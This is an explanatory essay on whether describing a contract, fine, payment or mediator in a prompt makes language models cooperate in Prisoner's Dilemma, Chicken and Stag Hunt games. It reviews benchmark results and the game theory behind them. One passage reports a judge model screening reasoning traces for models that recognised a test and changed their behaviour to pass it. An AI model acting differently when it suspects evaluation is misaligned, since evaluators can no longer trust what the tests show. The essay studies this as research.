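# Can a contract described in a prompt make language models cooperate in social dilemmas?

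## Social dilemmas, binding contracts and what a prompt can supply

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do or expect, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Arms races and overfishing are the usual examples. Social scientists study the problem with small games for points or money. Researchers now test large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on the same games, since companies have begun to use such models as agents that negotiate and buy on people's behalf. People have long used enforceable contracts to address social dilemmas. A simpler approach to try with a language model is to state in the prompt that a contract exists.

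*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a large set of short stories about AI risks. In one story, a defence minister must either commit to verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival accepts limits, and worst by accepting limits while the rival accelerates. If both accelerate, both end up worse off than if both had accepted limits. A model reads the story and picks an action. The story can also include a sentence or two describing a contract. In one version, the rival has entered a "binding legal agreement with significant penalties" that commits it to limits. In another, both sides have signed, and a minister who fails to limit faces "substantial monetary penalties". Text of this kind is a contract narrative, meaning that it describes a binding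 agreement but nothing outside the text enforces it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two relatives

The minister's problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (help the group at their own expense) or defect (help themselves at the group's expense). The game has four payoffs, from highest to lowest: T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the game looks like this, with the first player's points listed first in each cell.

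| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first player gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get models to cooperate, uses the same four payoffs and describes cooperating as giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 2.

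Two other games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, also appear in this literature. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and a driver gains by staying on course only if the other yields. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. "Cooperate" means yielding in Chicken and hunting the stag in Stag Hunt. The same four letters label the payoffs in both games, but their order changes. The numbers below are illustrative and follow the orderings in Cobben and colleagues' templates.

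| One player's points | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting alone (T) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mutual cooperation (R) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mutual defection (P) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperating alone (S) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma strictly meets the definition of a social dilemma given above. In the other two games, the better choice depends on what the other player does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) treats Stag Hunt as a problem of coordination risk, because cooperating is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to cooperate too.

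Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 2 − p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. In Chicken, cooperating earns 1 + p and defecting earns 3p, so defecting is better when p is above one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 point at every p. Learning that the other player will cooperate is therefore a reason to cooperate in Stag Hunt and to defect in Chicken, but it doesn't change which choice is better in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

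### What a binding contract does

In game theory, a binding contract changes the game. It may remove an action, so that a player who has promised to cooperate can no longer defect, or it may attach payments to actions. Tewolde and colleagues define their contracts in the second way, as transfers of points between players that create no new points.

The simplest payment is a fine f on anyone who defects. A player who faces a cooperator now compares R with T − f. A player who faces a defector compares S with P − f. Cooperation becomes dominant when it wins both comparisons:

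R > T − f and S > P − f, or equivalently, f > T − R and f > P − S.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both differences equal 1, so any fine above 1 point is enough. At f = 2, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 point instead of the 2 from cooperating, and a player who defects against a defector gets −1 instead of 0. A fine of exactly 1 leaves the player indifferent, and a fine of 0.9 should not change the choice of a player who cares only about points. The condition is the same if the defector pays the other player instead of a court, because a lone cooperator then gets S + f and the fines of two defectors cancel out, which gives the same two inequalities.

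The two differences, T − R and P − S, need not be equal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. A fine of 1.5 on defection turns that game into Chicken, because cooperating now scores more against a defector (0 rather than −0.5) while defecting still scores more against a cooperator (3.5 rather than 3). Where P − S is the larger difference, a middling fine produces a Stag Hunt instead. A contract that is too weak can therefore change the game into one where a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, rather than just slightly reducing cooperation. Doubtful enforcement has a similar effect. For a player who goes by average points, a fine of 2 that a court collects 40 per cent of the time is equivalent to a fine of 0.8.

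A contract's effect also depends on whom it binds. A two-sided contract binds both players, while a one-sided contract binds only the other player. If a one-sided contract forces the other player to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the free player can't be exploited but still earns 3 points by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A player who wants points will therefore defect.

Cheap talk means messages or promises that don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate should have no effect. A player who plans to defect has every reason to make the same promise, and defection remains the listener's dominant strategy even if the promise is honest. Talk is more likely to work in Stag Hunt. With the payoffs above, a hunter who plans to hunt hare would lose a point by persuading the other to hunt stag, so there is little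 reason to lie.

### What a prompt can supply instead

A contract narrative describes a binding commitment but is no more enforceable than cheap talk. It is arguably weaker than cheap talk, because the experimenter wrote it and no other party has promised anything.

In experiments on language models, however, the payoffs are also just text, and the model doesn't actually receive any points. A model that reads that defecting alone earns 3 points, and then that defecting incurs a fine of 2, has the same kind of evidence for both statements. If it believes both and cooperates, it has not misunderstood the game it was given. A contract is enforced, rather than just narrated, when the experimenter's software acts on it after the model chooses, for instance by subtracting the fine from the score or blocking the forbidden action. A model that makes only a single decision never finds out whether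 this happens.

A contract narrative might change a model's choice in three ways. First, the model might treat the described penalty as real, subtract it from the payoffs, and pick whichever option then earns the most. In that case, raising the fine should have no further effect once cooperating earns more than defecting, and the tone of the wording should not matter. Many prompts describe the fine only with a word like "substantial", so the model has to supply its own number.

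Another way a contract could work is by changing the model's expectations. Its own payoffs stay the same, but it becomes surer of what the other party will do. The arithmetic with p then applies, and the effect should reverse between Stag Hunt and Chicken.

The last route is through norms and instructions. Words like "contract" or "breach" may evoke the norm of keeping agreements, or the model may take the sentence as a hint about which answer the prompt's writer wants. In either case, the wording should matter much more than the game. A contract with an explicit fine of a tenth of a point would be a useful test. The fine is far too small to change the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that starts cooperating under it is probably not calculating payoffs.

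The routes make different predictions, and the table sets them out for a model that acts on one route alone.

| What changes | Other party bound, Prisoner's Dilemma | Other party bound, Chicken | Other party bound, Stag Hunt | Fine on the model's own defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Cooperation once the fine passes the threshold |
| Expectations | No effect, unless the model links the other's choice to its own | Less cooperation | More cooperation | Effect only through what the fine implies about the other party |
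| Norm or instruction | More cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation, even with a trivial fine |

A model can use several routes at once, so a single rise in cooperation will rarely identify the cause. Patterns across games and wordings are more informative.

The qualification under expectations comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was. The payoffs were the same at every score. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, and all six completed the switch somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Oddly, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 70 per cent cooperation at a score of 80 and then fell back to zero. The exact percentages are rough because each decision was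 sampled only ten times, but the overall pattern is clear.

Some of the models' written reasoning treats the score as the probability x that the other player makes the same choice. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a player who does not match always defects, cooperating earns 2x on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when x is above one half. If a player who does not match does the opposite, defecting earns 3 − 2x on average, and cooperating is better only when x is above three quarters. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory counts a player's own choice as evidence about the other's, while causal decision theory rules this out because one choice does not cause the other. Either way, the reasoning lets expectations about the other player lead to cooperation in a game where they should make no difference. A two-sided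 contract narrative could conceivably work this way, since it puts both parties in the same position.

Three of the nine models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. This behavior is hard to explain as an expected-value calculation and looks more like a response to a cue.

### The system prompt

A contract can be described to a chat model in the system prompt, which commonly holds the developer's or operator's instructions, or in the user's message that follows. In the system prompt, it may work as a standing order from whoever runs the model, while in the user's message it may be just another fact of the story. This difference is conjectured rather than measured, but studies vary in where they put the contract text, so comparing their results calls for care.

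The studies also differ in the rest of the prompt. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a neutral system prompt that told the model it was taking part in a study and should read the instructions carefully. They put the whole game in the user's message. Cobben and colleagues added their contract sentences after the story. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which works against any norm of keeping promises. When two studies reach different results about contracts, the difference may come from these other parts of the prompt.

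### How models play without a contract

The effect of a contract narrative has to be measured against how often a model cooperates without one, and that baseline has changed. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player held 100 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who received double. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0, a hundred times those in the table above. In 100 trials, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version 3 times. Li and Shirado concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative, though DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only 3 times without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated 96 times with it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast has largely disappeared in newer ones. Tewolde and colleagues found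 that recent models told to maximise points defect in single-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. In Kundu and colleagues' test, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

Results are quite different in repeated games. Affonso ran 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of about 37 per cent that he cites for people in one-shot games. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, while Google's became more cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones, which is closer to reciprocity than to greed. The survey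 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from exploratory studies that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that extra information in a prompt influences play in economic games relatively easily.

The baseline also limits how much a contract narrative can increase cooperation. If a model already cooperates in 96 out of 100 trials, the narrative can raise that rate by at most four percentage points, compared with 100 for a model that never cooperates. The same narrative can therefore look useless on one model and powerful on another only because their baselines differ.

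## Telling a model that it is itself bound and will be penalised

A one-sided contract lets the model defect without penalty. Under the two-sided contract that Cobben and colleagues call "Penalties", a model that defects by failing to take a named action, such as limiting autonomous weapons, faces substantial fines and possible legal consequences.

In terms of payoffs, this addition should work well if the fine is large enough. But the text never includes the amount, and many of the stories involve stakes that are hard to compare with money. In the defence minister's story, the worst outcome is that a rival's drone swarms outmatch the country's air defences. A state that expected to win regional dominance by accelerating would probably do so and pay the fine. A fine suits other stories better. In one, the head of safety at an AI company chooses between strict and loose safeguards while a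 competitor makes the same choice, and loose safeguards could win a group of profitable but risky customers. A court could plausibly set a fine larger than those profits.

The prompts also leave unclear who would pay the fine. The stories are in the first person ("I am the defense minister"), while the additions use "you". Cobben and colleagues describe the model as an adviser who recommends an action to somebody else, so a model could interpret the fine as falling on the minister. It could also take "you" literally and interpret the fine as falling on itself, even though it has signed nothing and has no money.

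The text combines a fine, a commitment by the other party and a named action that reads like an instruction. It could therefore work by changing the model's payoffs, by changing what the model expects the other party to do, or by getting the model to obey. Cobben and colleagues tried two other additions that help distinguish these explanations.

### A payment and a recommendation

In the addition called "Payments", the other party offers to pay the model a substantial sum if it takes the named action. In the conversational version, one of four that Cobben and colleagues wrote, the other party also assures the model that the payment makes this action "more profitable for you than any alternative", so the model doesn't have to guess whether the sum is large enough.

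Like a fine for defecting, a payment for cooperating must exceed both T − R and P − S. If T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the payment is 2, cooperating earns 4 points rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Both players' versions of the story include the offer, so each player would also owe the other 2 points whenever the other cooperates. This debt doesn't affect which choice is better for a player, because it depends only on what the other player does.

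A player learns less about the other party from an offer of payment than from a signed contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who intends to defect can profit from buying the other's cooperation. After paying 1.5 points, the defector is left with 1.5, compared with 1 from mutual defection. The minister's rival might therefore offer money in exchange for limits while planning to accelerate.

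In the third addition, which involves no money, a respected independent mediator "with expertise in this domain" has privately recommended the named action, on the grounds that it best balances the organisation's interests with the stability of the wider system. Nobody has signed anything, and ignoring the advice carries no penalty.

Game theorists use "mediator" in a more technical sense. Their mediator draws a combination of actions from a lottery that everyone knows about, then tells each player privately which action is theirs. The advice sustains itself if each player does best by following it, given that the others follow theirs. Economists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues describe their mediator in these terms, but the text that the models read mentions no lottery and doesn't reveal what the other party heard. In Stag Hunt, a recommendation to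 hunt stag can still be worth following for a player who assumes that the other hunter received the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no recommendation can give a player who wants points a reason to cooperate. (A mediator that actually chooses on the players' behalf is a different matter, because it changes the game.)

### The recommendation did best

Six models played all 1,535 scenarios with each addition, answering once for each party. Cobben and colleagues scored the two answers as a joint choice. Utilitarian accuracy is the share of joint choices with the highest total payoff, and Nash accuracy is the share that form a Nash equilibrium. The table also includes two additions that name only the other party's action: a message from that party and the one-sided contract.

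| Addition | Whose action the text names | Utilitarian accuracy | Nash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody's | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Message from the other party | The other party's | Between 0.65 and 0.93 | 0.52 |
| One-sided contract | The other party's | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Penalties | The model's own | Between 0.65 and 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Payments | The model's own | Between 0.65 and 0.93 | 0.39 |
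| Mediator | The model's own | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The mediator's gain of 0.31 is the largest of the five, and the one-sided contract's gain of 0.03 is the smallest. A points-maximising player would produce a different order, because it would respond to a large fine or payment and ignore a recommendation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The recommendation must have produced a great deal of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it gave the players no selfish reason to cooperate there. A score of 0.93 means that about 7 per cent of joint choices fell short of the best total. The Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for 490 of the 1,535 scenarios, so even if every failure had occurred in that game, both parties would still have cooperated in about 78 per cent of its scenarios. Without any addition to the prompt, the fifteen models in the benchmark's main comparison averaged 47 per cent.

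### Why lower Nash accuracy is not an error

Penalties lowered Nash accuracy by 0.02 and payments lowered it by 0.05. Much of this drop is due to the scoring rather than worse play, because Cobben and colleagues computed the equilibria from the original payoffs, before any fine or transfer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a 2-point fine for defecting makes mutual cooperation the only Nash equilibrium. A pair of models that switches from defecting to cooperating has moved from the old game's equilibrium to the new one's, which is the sensible response to a fine. The scoring still uses the old payoffs, so it counts the switch as a loss of Nash accuracy. Cobben and colleagues call such departures from the original equilibrium desirable when that equilibrium is bad for everyone.

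The effect differs in Stag Hunt, where hunting stag together was already an equilibrium. A pair that switches from mismatched choices to both hunting stag gains on both measures. The same holds in the benchmark's three remaining games (Coordination, Battle of the Sexes and No Conflict), where the best joint choices are also equilibria.

Two perfectly obedient models, which always took the named action, would never reach an original equilibrium in the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios or the 379 Chicken scenarios, and would always reach one in the other 666. Their Nash accuracy would therefore be 666 divided by 1,535, or 0.43. Their utilitarian accuracy would be about 0.98, below 1 only because in 6 per cent of the Chicken scenarios the total is highest when only one side yields.

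The mediator's scores of 0.42 and 0.93 are close to what perfect obedience would produce. But the baseline for Nash accuracy is 0.44, so this measure can hardly distinguish complete obedience from no effect at all. The drop under penalties carries little information for the same reason. The result for payments is slightly more informative. Nash accuracy there was 0.39, so at least 4 in every 100 joint choices must have missed an equilibrium that the named actions would have reached. Some models therefore did not simply do as the offer suggested.

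### Following a contract or following an instruction

All five additions contain a blank for an action. Cobben and colleagues filled it with the relevant party's action in the outcome that maximises Nash social welfare, the product of the two players' gains over their worst payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this outcome is always mutual cooperation, which utilitarian accuracy also counts as correct. The prompts for penalties, payments and the mediator therefore contain the benchmark's correct answer and tie it to the model's own decision.

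This suggests that the models may simply have been following an instruction, and that presenting it as a contract may have made no difference. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a sentence stating that the model should limit, or that it must limit or pay, is close to an instruction to limit.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Nash accuracy fell slightly in every case with penalties, payments or the mediator, which all name the model's own action. It rose by 0.08 or more with both the message and the one-sided contract, which name the other party's action. This difference covers all three declines, whereas Cobben and colleagues' suggestion that accuracy fell where an addition changed incentives or brought in a third party needs one reason for penalties and payments and another for the mediator.

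One defence of the contract is that contracts are supposed to work partly as instructions. A person who signs an agreement to limit weapons learns what to do by reading it, and many people keep agreements without calculating the fine. If a company only wants its purchasing agent to honour a deal, it may not care whether the agent weighs the penalty or just follows the instruction. The difference matters when instructions conflict. If the fine is large enough, an agent that weighs penalties should keep a contract even when its operator has told it to maximise profit, whereas an agent that just follows instructions might obey whichever is more recent or more forceful.

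The other defence applies mainly to the mediator. A respected expert's recommendation is evidence about which action is best, and an adviser who knows little about autonomous weapons should take it into account. Models could follow the mediator for that reason without treating the advice as an order. This explanation is weaker for the minister's story than for some others, because the story already ranks the four outcomes and puts accelerating alone as the best for the minister. An expert can't improve on that ranking, but can persuade the minister to care about more than their own side's advantage.

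Simple controls would help separate these possibilities. One is to name the action without any contract, for example by ending the story with the sentence "Choose to limit". If that sentence alone produced most of the mediator's gain, the signatures, fines and experts would be unnecessary. Another is to write a contract for the harmful action, so that a minister who fails to accelerate pays the fine. Models that weigh penalties or follow instructions should cooperate less under this contract, while a model that merely associates contracts with decent behaviour should not. A third control is to describe a signed contract between the parties on an unrelated subject, such as an office lease.

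| Added text in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Model weighs penalties | Model follows instructions | Contracts evoke good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation named, no contract | No change | More cooperation | Little change |
| Large fine for failing to defect | Less cooperation | Less cooperation | No drop in cooperation |
| Contract on an unrelated subject | No change | No change | More cooperation |

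Testing the harmful contract requires models that already cooperate often, since a model that already defects has no room to change. In the main comparison, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and pairs of DeepSeek V3.2 in 8 per cent, so testing a contract for accelerating would be informative with Claude and nearly useless with DeepSeek. Testing the effect of naming cooperation without a contract requires models that rarely cooperate, so DeepSeek would suit it well.

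*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports a related result about threats. It studies agents designed to respond to threats against a harmless substitute target as they would to threats against something they value. To test this, the researchers needed models that could tell a serious threat from a pointless one, where the target has no reason to mind what is threatened. In preliminary experiments, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to instruct them not to.

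A model that pays as readily to avoid a meaningless consequence as a harmful one does not seem to be weighing penalties. But the researchers offer a more charitable explanation. People seldom make pointless threats, so a model will have read few of them in training. Someone who demands 100 dollars and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread if refused probably has some reason to think the bread matters to the target. A model might likewise assume that nobody would write an unspecified fine into a contract unless it was large enough to hurt. Stating a trivial amount would rule out that assumption, which is one more reason to put numbers in the contract. Some models in the same preliminary experiments seemed never to give in to threats, and the researchers extended the prompt to get more varied responses.

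### Four wordings

Cobben and colleagues wrote each addition in four styles. The conversational version of the penalty addition is described above. The formal version refers to a "penalty-backed agreement" and to "predetermined financial sanctions and legal remedies". In the version that stresses credibility, a reputable institution enforces the penalties consistently and fairly. The moral version mentions that both parties have agreed to penalties, but emphasises mutual accountability and calls non-compliance a breach of trust.

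Comparing the styles could help show why the additions work. If models weigh penalties, the credibility version should work best, because a fine is weaker when its enforcement is doubtful. If they respond to the norm of keeping agreements, the moral version should work best. If they are following an instruction, the style should make little difference, because all four versions name the same action.

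The versions differ in more than style. The conversational penalty is "substantial", the formal one is "predetermined", and the moral one is given no size. The formal and moral payment offers leave out the assurance that the named action will be the most profitable. The conversational mediator has expertise in the field, while the mediator in the credibility version has a record of resolving similar dilemmas to everyone's benefit, which amounts to an argument for following the advice. A difference in results between two versions could come from any of these changes. A cleaner test would change only one thing in the sentence, such as the probability of enforcement.

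The models' ranking, at least, does not seem to depend much on the wording. Cobben and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash consistently had the highest utilitarian accuracy across the variants.

### Six models and a figure that doesn't fit

The average gain in utilitarian accuracy ranged from 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2, with Qwen3 30B at 0.26. These averages cover both the additions that name the model's own action and the two that don't, so they measure how much the models respond to added text in general rather than to penalties.

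These figures set a rough lower limit on the gain from the additions. If none of the other three models gained less than GPT-5 Mini, the mean gain over all six was at least 0.12. The mediator and the one-sided contract can't produce that mean by themselves. If each model's figure weights the five additions equally, the message, the penalties and the payments must have produced an average gain of about 0.09 or more. Penalties and payments therefore probably helped, but this calculation can't show how much each contributed.

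The figures for GPT-5 Mini are inconsistent. Cobben and colleagues report a gain of 0.04 in its accuracy, but they give its accuracy as 0.84 under the mechanisms and 0.67 in the main comparison, without any addition, which is a difference of 0.17. Sampling noise is far too small to explain the discrepancy, since they estimate the standard error of one model's rate over the full set at 0.7 percentage points, or 0.9 for the noisiest model.

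The figures still conflict if the gain of 0.04 is correct. GPT-5 Mini would reach 0.71 with the additions, while DeepSeek V3.2, which starts at 0.46 and gains 0.31, would reach 0.77. GPT-5 Mini could not be among the three highest scorers, but Cobben and colleagues report that it is. The numbers would agree if the mechanism experiments used a separate baseline of about 0.80 for this model, perhaps from a different run or a different way of reading its answers. The claim that GPT-5 Mini barely responds to the additions is doubtful until somebody resolves the conflict.

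Raw gains favour models that start low, so it is fairer to compare how much of the available room for improvement each model gained. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 0.31 out of a possible 0.54, or 57 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 57 per cent of its available room, although its raw gain was only 0.12, from 0.79 in the main comparison to 0.91 with the additions. Gemini 3 Flash gained 51 per cent and Qwen3 30B 39 per cent. GPT-5 Mini gained 52 per cent if its accuracy of 0.84 is correct, which is similar to the others, but 12 per cent if its gain of 0.04 is correct, which would make it the clear exception. These shares use starting points from the main comparison, which the mismatch between GPT-5 Mini's two figures gives some reason to distrust, but they suggest that models differ less in their responsiveness than the range of raw gains from 0.04 to 0.31 implies.

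The largest gain also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, Cobben and colleagues reported improvements of up to 18 per cent, for the same number of scenarios and models. The share of cases in which models failed to choose the best joint action hardly changed, from 38 to 39 per cent. The revision must therefore have mainly affected the experiments with additions, or how Cobben and colleagues scored them. Because the largest gain rose from 18 to 31 points between versions, it is best treated as approximate.

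### Stakes that exist only in the text

A fine described in a prompt can work as a fine only if models act on stakes that exist nowhere else. Prompt writers have tried to create such stakes for years by offering chatbots tips for good work or threatening them with punishment for bad work. These offers and threats are useful to compare with the contract additions because they usually raise the stakes without telling the model which answer to give.

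*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of manipulative behaviour in six tasks, distinguishes between binding and verbal incentives. Binding incentives are built into the task, as when a bargaining game subtracts an expected penalty from the payoff. Verbal incentives are statements like those operators put in system prompts, such as "you are graded on accuracy". Verbal incentives had no effect on the models' behaviour in the four tasks that included them. The study concludes that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to bind a model to it, but does not rule out that incentives in general can shape behaviour.

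The lack of effect from raising the stakes is compatible with the results for penalties and payments, which also exist only in a prompt, if the prompts in Cobben and colleagues' experiments worked mainly by naming an action. A model can learn what to do from reading about a fine for failing to limit, but it learns nothing new about this from reading that it will be graded on accuracy. The evidence is indirect, since manipulation tasks differ from social dilemmas in many other ways, and a null result in four tasks might not extend to a fifth. It is, however, consistent with the mediator's success, where text that named an action had a large effect without raising the stakes.

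There is still reason to expect money to matter, because models learn from text that people wrote, and money changes how hard people work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests whether models have picked up this pattern. Its prompts include an offer of money, a human persona, both, or neither. If models respond to money by imitating people, the offer should have more effect on a model playing a human.

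Results for one small model suggest that the imitation may extend to what a model says about itself but not to how well it performs. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had Mistral 7B rate itself before and after a task, with various kinds of encouragement or pressure in the prompt. An offer of money raised the average rating before the task from 81.0 to 85.0, and a threatened loss of money raised it to 89.2. Neither improved performance. The average score was 5.11 without any incentive, 5.01 with the offer and 5.06 with the threat, and only the drop under the offer was statistically significant. The threat did make the answers about 4 per cent longer. A prompt designed to induce guilt raised the initial rating slightly more than either the offer or the threat, and it left performance unchanged.

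Mistral 7B is small and old by current standards, so these numbers are weak evidence about the models that companies now use as agents. They still illustrate a problem for studies of contracts, because the fine might appear in a model's written reasoning, even as a concern, without influencing the choice. Researchers can test for this by varying the fine and checking whether the choice changes.

Another possibility is that money is the wrong reward. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead offers models outcomes that they themselves rank as desirable. In one task, the model writes a report on what went wrong in an incident, and the prompt promises that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if expert evaluators choose its report as the best. The evaluators never see the promise, so it can affect their verdict only by changing the quality of the report. The main finding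 is a gap between what models prefer and what they will work for. The study also includes prompts that urge the model to make a maximum effort, or that call the writer world-class rather than skilled. This allows a comparison between an incentive and a direct instruction on the same task, which the experiments on penalties lack.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) shows how to add stakes to a choice without hinting at the answer. A model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, both in tokens. The researchers leave that choice unchanged and add a short explanation of what the final number of tokens will determine. It might be how many extra GPU cores (the processors that run AI models) the recipient gets for future tasks, or how strongly developers steer the recipient's later responses towards helpful behaviour. A human recipient gets 10 dollars per token. The explanation favours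 neither option, so a change in the model's choices would have to come from the stakes. A contract experiment could similarly list a numerical fine for each combination of actions without stating which action the parties had agreed on.

All of these designs depend on the model believing the prompt. To check for disbelief, Cobben and colleagues had another model read reasoning traces from ten models and flag those in which the model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. The judge flagged 9 of 2,666 traces, or 0.34 per cent. This suggests that open suspicion was rare, but a model can discount an implausible fine without writing that down, and for several models the judge had only summaries of the reasoning.

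If models do learn to discount such statements, false offers do harm beyond the experiment. A developer may one day want to make a model an offer and keep it, and would have to promise more to have the same effect on a model that doubts the offer. A single false offer does little harm, since models usually carry no memory from one conversation to the next. The harm would come when later models are trained on accounts of fictional fines and unpaid tips. Researchers who want to avoid this can carry out the terms they describe, or they can tell the model that the contract is hypothetical, though it may then respond differently.

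## Stories, defaults and other wording that contains no contract

The five additions to Cobben and colleagues' prompts raised utilitarian accuracy by between 0.03 and 0.31. Almost any change to a prompt might shift how often a model cooperates, so the size of these gains is hard to judge without a comparison. Several experiments have changed the text around a social dilemma without mentioning an agreement, a promise or a penalty, and their results provide a rough baseline for judging the effect of a contract narrative.

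### Prose or a list

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the smallest changes, to the prompt's format. Pairs of identical models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt described each model as a strategic participant who should maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play and stay competitive. One version put this in two sentences of prose, another put nearly the same words in a four-item list, and a third used a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the list. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

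Much of this gap built up during play. Two models that react to each other can turn one early defection into a long run of them, which can't happen in a single decision like the defence minister's. When GPT-5.2 faced simple programs with fixed strategies instead of a copy of itself, switching from prose to the list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average, which is still a large effect for a change of layout. The software also recorded a defection whenever it failed twice to read a model's answer, which would exaggerate the gap if one format produced more unreadable answers.

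Moral vocabulary had a smaller effect. Ye and colleagues kept the prose description but reworded the rules of the game. One version presented the choice as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person, and another described it in terms of risk. The largest gap between any two versions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and between 3.3 and 9.0 points for the other models. But GPT-5.2 already cooperated almost always with the prose description, so moral language had little room to increase its cooperation.

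### Bedtime stories

A contract narrative makes a prompt longer as well as adding a contract, so it should be compared with added text that has nothing to do with cooperation. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, included such text in an experiment on storytelling. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, played five rounds of a public goods game, which is a social dilemma for groups. In each round, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes t tokens ends the round with

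10 − t + 1.5 × (everyone's contributions) / 4.

Each contributed token returns 0.375 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.625. A player therefore earns the most in any single round by contributing nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

Before the first round, each player read that its behaviour was influenced by a "bedtime story your mother read to you every night". Eight of the stories were about cooperation and two were incoherent. For comparison, some groups received no story, and others were told to maximise their own reward. In a second set of games, one of the four players was a program that never contributed. The table gives the share of their tokens that the models contributed.

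| Text in every model's prompt | Four models | Three models and a program that never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| No story | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Two incoherent stories | 0.66 and 0.72 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Eight stories about cooperation | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.72 |

The cooperative stories averaged 0.86, which is 0.31 above the result with no story. The incoherent stories averaged 0.69, so nearly half of that gain also appeared with text that had no message about cooperation. One possible reason is the sentence about a mother and her bedtime stories, which also accompanied the incoherent stories. A prompt with that sentence and no story would have tested this.

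The cooperative stories lost their advantage when one player never contributed, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.60 for the nonsense. Evidently, a story about teamwork did not make the models contribute regardless of what the others did. Experiments with a single decision can't show whether a contract narrative would work any better with a partner who ignores it.

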